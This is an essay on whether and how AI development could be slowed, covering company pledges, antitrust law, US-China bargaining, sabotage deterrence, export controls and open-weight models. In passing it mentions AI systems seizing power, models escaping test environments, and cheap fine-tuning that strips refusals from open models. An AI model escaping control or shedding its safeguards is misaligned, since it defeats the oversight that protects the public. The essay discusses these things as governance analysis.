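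On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman said these limits could rise as safety measures improved and as people became more capable. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal for developers to agree on the limits and have safeguards in place before each increase. This would cap capability, while Anthropic's wait limits how fast it grows. Developers would need to agree on a measure of capability, which would have the same difficulties as perplexity and benchmark scores.

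### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that its own promises should affect other companies through what Amodei calls the "race to the top". A careful company publishes its safety techniques so that others can copy them, and shows that careful practices are compatible with commercial success. Its rivals then have to match those practices to attract staff and customers. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

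Even if a race to the top does lead AI companies to copy each other's safety practices, it probably works better for publishing risk reports than for slowing development. Rivals will copy a practice that attracts researchers or customers and takes little time, but customers who want the newest model won't reward a long delay.

Another difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that the strategy works best for the leading company, and "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader shows its rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to spend more. Whether its good example outweighs this depends on how much time the field loses. In Gan's model, described earlier, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If a careful leader brought dangerous AI forward by three months, the lost research would raise the danger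 by about 29%. The leader's influence would have to reduce the danger by more than 22% to offset this, and by 40% if the leader brought the date forward by six months.

Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic. Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead several times for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. But nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic. A company can also use the argument to justify staying ahead whatever happens, so being willing to lose a lead is better evidence of sincerity than wanting one.

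### What competition law allows

Companies that want to slow down together have to consider antitrust law. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down by itself makes no agreement, so it does not violate Section 1. Altman was therefore right that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before improving its own safety.

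The risk grows as cooperation gets closer to deciding how fast companies compete:

| Form of cooperation | Likely position in American law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down on its own decision | Lawful |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a limit on all of them | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| They share findings about attacks or dangerous model behaviour | Usually lawful if they do not share prices or product plans |
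| They write a common safety test that each may choose to use | Usually lawful if the process is fair to outsiders |
| They all promise not to release a model until it passes the test | Uncertain, depending on its effects |
| They agree on a maximum speed or a common release date | Most likely to be illegal |
| A law imposes the same limit on everyone | No agreement between the companies is needed |

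Courts judge most cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing how it harms competition against how it helps competition. A safety standard can pass if it improves products or makes them easier for buyers to compare. Courts condemn some agreements without this weighing, especially "naked" restraints, whose only purpose is to reduce competition. An agreement between rivals to produce less usually falls into that category, and a court might treat an agreement to improve their models more slowly the same way.

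Under US antitrust law, companies cannot easily defend an agreement to limit competition by saying it protects the public from danger. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the law does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing a safety benefit against a loss of competition.

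Authorities have also acted against agreements about the speed of innovation. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big carmakers for jointly delaying pollution controls, and the case was settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Those companies held back a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would delay their own products to allow time for safety work. A court might accept this distinction, but few company lawyers would want to rely on it.

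Four subscribers to AI services filed the first lawsuit six days after Amodei's September essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all paying users (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this will make subscriptions worth less. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to "collective restraint".

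An antitrust case accusing AI companies of agreeing to slow down would look weak if their public statements were the only evidence. Since a 2007 US Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an agreement, and companies can behave alike without having made one. But a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damage suffered, and even an unsuccessful suit can force companies to hand over internal messages. That threat is enough for lawyers to keep rival companies from discussing the speed of development at all.

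Amodei asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. A safe harbour would enable them by declaring certain kinds of cooperation lawful in advance. The companies wanted more and asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but favoured guidance. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

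Agencies can issue antitrust guidance quickly, but they can also withdraw it easily, and a business review letter would not stop customers from suing. Some existing laws give more protection. Under one, companies that register a joint research project or a standards body are liable only for actual damages, rather than triple. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. That is probably true of shared tests and incident reports, but an agreement to limit the pace of development would need the strongest protection available.

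### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. In his personal opinion, the rules would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let existing ones cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company was not worried enough to delay selling its shares.

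Rules can protect incumbents, the companies already established in a market, by imposing fixed costs. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A joint slowdown could also be profitable in itself, since companies could keep selling their current models while spending less on new ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace their development because doing so raises their expected profits. That motive makes restraint more likely to last, but it is also the motive a regulator would expect to find in a cartel.

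The effect on newcomers depends on what the agreement limits. A cap on the most capable models binds the leader first and gives everyone else time to catch up, as in the pacing model. Incumbents would gain if the agreement slowed every developer equally or let its members decide who could join the frontier. To guard against this, a safe harbour could cover only frontier models, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, admit government observers and expire unless Congress renewed it. Exempting small developers from the audits would reduce newcomers' costs, but small developers can also train dangerous models as methods improve.

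The danger could be real even if people are right to suspect the companies' motives. If a slowdown is necessary, a law would address that suspicion better than an exemption would, because elected officials would set the limit and the companies would not need to agree on anything. One of the Chamber's experts also favoured regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to make their models safe. Karpf wants the government to enforce the rules too, and cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who thinks the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

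The Trump administration has so far rejected both routes. It told the companies to police themselves, but dismissed their request for permission to slow down together as "moat-digging". Each company must therefore decide how far it is willing to fall behind by slowing down alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. They could then pass a pacing law, but would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

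## Bargaining between states

Unlike companies, a government can impose the same limit on every developer in its territory, so no developer has to trust the others or fear an antitrust suit. But the limit does not apply abroad, so a government considering one has to think about what its rivals will do.

### How states differ from companies

A company that loses a race loses customers, but a government that expects to lose may fear for its country's independence. Such a government imagines that the winner would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, so offering it a share of the profits would not remove its fear.

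No court can enforce a treaty against a state as it would a contract against a company. If one state breaks a treaty, the others can only withdraw what they gave in return, impose sanctions or threaten force. An agreement between rival states therefore lasts only while each prefers keeping it to breaking it and facing the consequences.

Stafford and Trager point out that a government can control exports, restrict academic exchanges or nationalise a technology even when private firms do the research. It can therefore promise restraint on behalf of all the country's developers, but it can also use subsidies and exemptions from safety rules to speed them up.

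### Must a democracy race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four premises: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will have a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who controls it first, and some other state is racing or soon will be. Americans who argue this way usually add that a democracy would use such power better than an authoritarian state. Altman and Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

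People who favour racing answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that slowing AI would also slow safety research, because researchers need advanced systems to study and may need those systems' help. Amodei used to argue this, before he decided that current models were good enough to study.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. They describe five routes to catastrophe: an AI system seizes power, its owners misuse it, a rival starts a preventive war, a series of shocks breaks society down, or people gradually hand over control. Building AI that does what its owner intends removes only the first danger. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop however advanced the technology is. A race could also destabilize nuclear deterrence. If AI could locate submarines and missile launchers, a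 disarming first strike might look possible, and fear of one could lead states to keep their weapons ready to launch at short notice.

They also doubt that leading the race would bring dominance. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15, but perhaps not rivals at level 29. To keep a wide gap, the leader would have to prevent theft. In 2025, observers generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a common five-step scale, where five means being able to resist a determined and well-resourced state.

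These dangers and doubts explain the two changes to the payoffs described earlier. A third change adds the gains from cooperation. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how likely a rival must be to hold back for a state to do better by holding back too.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
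| As its advocates see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | No chance is enough |
| With the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | No chance is enough |
| With doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Certainty, and then only a tie |
| With the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | More than one in three |

The dangers of racing and the doubts about dominance do not justify restraint by themselves, because in the third row a state with the slightest doubt about its rival still does better to race. The case for restraint depends on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters, but the order alone does not settle how likely a rival's restraint must be to justify holding back, and that probability could be anywhere between zero and one. Their value of 5 also assumes that states which hold back will manage to cooperate on safety,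 which is much of what their opponents doubt.

Even without that assumption, their claim that racing makes rivals race could favour restraint. They argue that racing convinces rivals that they are in danger and that mutual restraint is hopeless. With the payoffs in the second row, if a rival has a 70% chance of holding back when the first state does, restraint is worth 2.1 on average. Racing would be worth 3.1 if the rival's decision were independent, but only 1.3 if racing cut the chance of the rival's restraint to 10%. Racing is worse than restraint only if it cuts that chance below about 37%, so it has to change the rival's behaviour a great deal.

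In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and developers were publishing many frontier models. Officials now speak openly of a contest for supremacy, which makes it harder to assume that a rival has yet to decide whether to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

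### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could persuade its rival to stay out of the race by sharing knowledge. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one. The gap between them stays constant, the laggard gets better technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to finish first. If either side breaks the deal, both race.

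In their worked example, a period of research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and has a 40% chance of producing a discovery. An ordinary discovery earns 0.9 a period, which the two states split once both have it. One discovery in ten is transformative AI, which ends the race, gives the winner 1 in every later period and lowers the loser's payoff by 4. Accidents from each state's research lower each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 a period, and a payoff loses 5% of its value for each period of delay. The table shows each side's total gain, under these assumptions, from keeping the deal instead of breaking it.

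| Gap in discoveries | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | −4.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 5.8 |

A deal in which the laggard gives up the race and the leader shares its discoveries holds only at a gap of two. At a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. At a gap of three, the leader is tempted to stop sharing, because withholding a single discovery earns it an extra 0.45 per period permanently, worth 9 in total. The laggard is too far behind for the leader's risk of losing the race to outweigh that gain.

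Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary advances are valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would continue its research. If they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out on its own, and if they are worth too much, the deal fails at every gap. A heavy penalty for losing the race can help the deal hold. If the penalty is only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader has too little to fear from a race and breaks the deal whatever the gap.

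The leader keeps its side of a deal because the laggard can resume racing. Cash payments can fail because they don't stop the laggard from falling further behind. Once the laggard is far behind, the leader can stop paying, and a laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance. A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, since the laggard can take the money and race anyway. In some cases, though, cash works when sharing technology does not.

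The deal can survive even if one side cannot monitor the other. Suppose the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if there is an accident or the laggard openly uses what it has learned. Cheating is still not worthwhile for the laggard if transformative AI is far off, or if accidents are common or severe. If instead the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one at fixed intervals, with a missed delivery counting as a breach. But a leader that has made no recent discoveries may have nothing left to share, so the deal could end even though neither side cheated. Stafford and Trager examined the two cases separately, so they did not show that a deal would hold if neither side could monitor the other.

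The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar trade, offering help with civilian nuclear power to states that gave up the bomb. It is much less clear what a leader in AI could share safely, because a better training method improves dangerous models as well as medical ones. The leader could instead let the laggard use finished models over the internet, but Stafford and Trager count this as a form of payment, and it has the same weakness as cash.

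The United States also unintentionally shares a good deal of technology through distillation, espionage and published research. A lagging state that already gets this technology without giving anything up has less reason to accept restraint in exchange for more of it. Better security would therefore give the United States something to trade, as well as protecting its lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

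A state that cannot get a rival to hold back by offering something in return might try to force it to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would sabotage the project, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. If every power expects this, none should expect to gain by trying to reach superintelligence alone.

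Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how often the sabotage would succeed. Suppose a successful attempt at superintelligence is worth 100 to the state, and a failed one costs it L. If rivals can stop two attempts in three, they deter the state as long as L is above 50. If better security lets them stop only one in three, L has to be above 200, so they must threaten four times the harm.

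Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about escalation because governments would guard leading AI projects closely, and AI systems might find and repair weaknesses faster than foreign hackers could exploit them. Missiles could then be the only credible threat left. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a month after *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States launches cyberattacks on China's leading AI project, but they do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Isolating a site this way is an ordinary defence, though the scenario is not evidence that it would work.

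Training runs are also much harder to detect than missile launches. Suppose a rival secretly attempts a banned training run in one year out of twenty, and intelligence agencies detect 80% of these attempts but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. Only about 30% of their alarms would be real. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a project that had broken no rule, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

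Both sides must also believe the threat of sabotage for it to deter either of them. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not expect an attack on its data centres, and will see one as unprovoked aggression. An agreed limit on training would help by making clear what would trigger an attack. Sabotage would then punish the breach of a known rule, much as the return to racing does in Stafford and Trager's bargain.

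Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and states would eventually need only small sites that are hard to find and hit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states might train their AI systems to work against foreign rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. Yet an open race also raises the danger of war, and they do not settle whether such a race is worse than deterrence. They see deterrence mainly as a possible way to gain time for cooperation.

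### Export controls

The United States already tries to slow China's AI development by restricting its access to advanced chips. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is still the most advanced one Chinese buyers can get under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

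Such controls can make it safer for American companies to slow down. If American developers have a seven-month lead and go at half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead lasts 14 months. If chip shortages hold Chinese developers to 80% of full speed, it lasts 23 months. These figures assume that the controls work and that Chinese progress does not depend on copying American models. If it does, an American slowdown would slow China too.

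The effect of export controls on a bargain is less certain. In Stafford and Trager's example, widening the gap from one discovery to two makes a deal possible, but widening it to three makes the leader lose interest. Nobody knows how many such discoveries a real lead equals. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint, though it would lose that leverage once China could make equally good chips.

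US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to develop their own, and guessed that they were "probably many years behind". If they catch up, inspectors will no longer be able to track nearly all new chips by watching TSMC's factories. Export controls that speed up this effort help the United States stay ahead now but make a future agreement harder to check.

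It is hard to say how much the controls have damaged trust. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the latest ones will test the limits of the détente between the United States and China. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes Presidents Trump and Xi holding hands and briefly hugging three days after the announcement. The restrictions did not stop the leaders from talking, but a summit is a much smaller commitment than giving up a technology. China may be less willing to make that commitment to a country that is trying to keep it behind. It has also had its own draft export controls since October.

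### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the US and China added AI to their trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first AI talks, in New York, according to 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

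The announcement left out most of the details that would make an incident channel useful. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

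A government that alerts another state to an escaped model reveals that its developers have lost control of it, and perhaps how capable it is. Without agreed rules on reporting, the government may stay silent until the other state finds out. Its alerts also depend on what its companies tell it. A working alert channel could make deterrence less dangerous, because a state that saw an attack by a runaway model could learn that nobody had ordered it.

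The United States and China had set the next round of their AI dialogue for November. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

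Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's calls for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Neither Bessent's remarks on the results nor Xinhua's account mentions a separate round of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held one in November as planned.

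Even on Bessent's account, the agreement limits what armies do with AI and leaves developers free to build it as fast as they like. Neither side has explained how it would check that the other keeps a human involved. Both sides give up little by agreeing, since few commanders want to hand over the decision to start a war. Such an agreement can still be worth having if it reduces the fear of an automated attack, and it gives officials practice in discussing AI. But it is weak evidence of whether either government would accept an agreement that required larger concessions.

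The public positions of the United States and China on international rules remain far apart. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China sounds more willing to coordinate, but a country that is behind gives up less by asking the country ahead to accept limits. Trump and Xi's next chance to go further is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

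### Other governments

The European Union has no frontier AI developer, but frontier developers want access to its market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). A company with worldwide revenue of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion.

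The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after the escapes from test environments described earlier. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the law exempts research and so does not cover such tests. If they are right, European law will do little to constrain the stage of development that matters most for pacing, because a developer could keep its best model out of Europe and use it internally to build the next one.

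Middle powers (countries with some influence but no frontier developer) have a stronger interest in restraint than the United States or China, because they would share the harm from a disaster but cannot win the race. A few also control things the two leaders need. The Netherlands licenses exports of ASML's chip-making machines, Taiwan and South Korea make essential chips, and other countries host data centres. Together they could agree to supply only developers that accept inspections. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for defence, so they are unlikely to try this against American wishes. Countries that host data centres could more easily require operators to report large training runs, although a developer might then build somewhere else.

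Some American legislators want to stop the race at home without waiting for an international agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

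China's response to a US ban would depend on how its leaders see the race. In the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, a rival that knows the United States will hold back gets 5 by also holding back and 3 by racing, so the ban would make Chinese restraint more likely. In the first row, the rival gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing, so China could take advantage of the ban by racing. Congress could reduce that danger by writing a law that lapses if China races, but it would need a reliable way to detect whether China was doing so.

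## Open-weight models and developers outside any agreement

Even if the United States and China both passed laws to slow AI development, people could keep using and changing the models that developers had already published. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). It could do this because customers reached those models through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. No government could cut off access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 in this way once people had downloaded its weights.

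### What publication changes

A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it, fix it or ban customers who misuse it. An open-weight developer can publish an improved version, but users can keep the old one, and the developer often doesn't know who they are. One developer can make a model available to everyone even if every other developer would have withheld it, which makes publication a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

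Users can also remove the safeguards. The law firm Baker McKenzie warns that bad actors can more easily strip protections from open models and use them for cyberattacks. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used one graphics chip and less than $200 to give Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model extra training, after which it refused very few harmful requests. The biggest models are much larger now, so retraining them this way costs more, but still only a tiny fraction of what it costs to train a model from scratch.

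An agreement needs parties to sign it and sites to inspect. Thousands of strangers may use a published model on their own computers, so an agreement on its use would have neither. An agreement could still cover training, because a company that published this year's model needs a large data centre to build next year's.

Few organisations can afford a large training run. The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained its open-weight LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips, Trivium China (2026) reports. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, 50,000 chips would cost $3.6 million a day. Running a published model is far cheaper. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes if each is stored in half a byte. About 20 Nvidia H100 chips have enough memory for that, so a university group could run Kimi K3 for $60 an hour at the same rent.

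Volunteers and academics can adapt frontier models but cannot train them. A pacing agreement could therefore exempt them for now and bind only the companies with large computing clusters. Small groups matter more for misuse than for pacing, because criminals with similarly modest resources can change which requests a published model refuses.

### Why developers give their models away

A company that spends heavily on a model and then gives it away usually expects to earn money elsewhere. When Meta was publishing its Llama models in 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Alibaba's Eddie Wu said in 2025 that he wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android away and profits from the services that run on it, and Alibaba similarly gives Qwen away and profits from its cloud business.

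Cheap open models also take income from closed rivals. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price.

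Open models bring the Chinese government influence abroad. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's bid to lead AI governance would lack traction without models that people around the world want to use. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 just before a Shanghai conference where China presented a new international AI organisation with 29 founding members. According to DW, Chinese companies also responded to American chip controls by concentrating on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology.

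In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial reason for publishing. He described it as more a cultural act than a business one, and said engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work. He also thought keeping a model closed would hold competitors back only temporarily.

Other developers want technology that no supplier can take away. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, praises a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," he writes. The American restrictions in June gave foreign users good reason to share this concern. Some American companies depend on foreign models too. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's commerce ministry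 (MOFCOM) cites nearly 200 American start-ups that asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

These motives can change. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as it approached superintelligence. A company that releases model weights for commercial reasons may stop once its model is good enough to sell, even if no one has asked it to stop for safety reasons.

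### How far behind open models are

Raschka measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score of 337. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to the 93 days given earlier. The best closed model scored 368 on that date.

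Most other methods give a longer lag. Epoch AI's average for 2026 is four months, up from three in an earlier estimate. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. It also found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the rise in Epoch AI's average is a reason to doubt that they will.

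The measured lag also depends on the test. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in hacking than in general ability. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post covering 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers of open models may have trained them on the public questions or similar ones, which would inflate their scores. These figures, like other public rankings, leave out unreleased models, so they probably understate the lag.

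### If the leaders pause

Suppose open-weight developers are L months behind and closed developers stop completely for P months. If the open-weight developers continue at their old speed, the gap shrinks to L − P. If they started four months behind, they would catch up after four months and be eight months ahead after a year. A closed developer that believed this would not agree to a long pause.

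However, followers that copy the leaders would slow down too, as noted earlier. To see how much, let h be the share of the followers' progress that they make on their own, and suppose they copy the rest. As the gap shrinks, they have less left to copy. A simple way to represent this is to set their speed during the pause, as a fraction of the old speed, at

h + (1 − h) × (remaining gap / L)

When the leaders are moving, this keeps the lag steady at L. When the leaders stop, the gap closes after

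L × ln(1/h) / (1 − h) months

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table uses a lag of four months. Its last column shows what would happen if the leaders also managed to stop all copying on the day the pause began.

| Followers' own share of their progress | Gap closes after | Followers' lead after a one-year pause | Gap closes after, with no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
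| 80% | 4.5 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 3.2 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 0.8 months | 20 months |

Followers that depend on leaders for progress would catch up only a little later during a pause than independent ones, but they would then pull ahead by much less. If they make only a fifth of their progress themselves, a year-long pause would put them less than a month ahead. Better security before a pause would also help leaders considerably, because a follower that can't copy their work takes much longer to close the gap.

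### How much of the catching-up is copying?

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the form of copying that the two governments argue about most. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, as in the bottom row of the table.

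In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. All six are Chinese companies that publish open-weight models. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies described fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers that hid where requests came from. They wrote only that Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

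China's commerce ministry had already rejected such charges in July. It said they lacked evidence, credited the companies' own research and added that many American companies distil Chinese models. In talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

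The ministry also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly to be copies. This is a fair point about the newest American model, which rivals may have had only weeks to query, but they could still have been steadily copying earlier ones.

The same US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has given a figure for h. Millions of exchanges suggest extensive copying, but they do not show how much it improved the models. Someone could measure this by training the same model with and without the American answers, but the companies best placed to do so have little reason to publish the result. h seems unlikely to be near zero, because distillation does not reproduce all of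 a leading model's abilities and developers still need a lot of computing power of their own.

### China's draft export controls

Beijing now also wants to guard its own technology. On 16 October, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. It invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register transfers in the meantime. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣智慧, 2026), the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that used at least 10^26 training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

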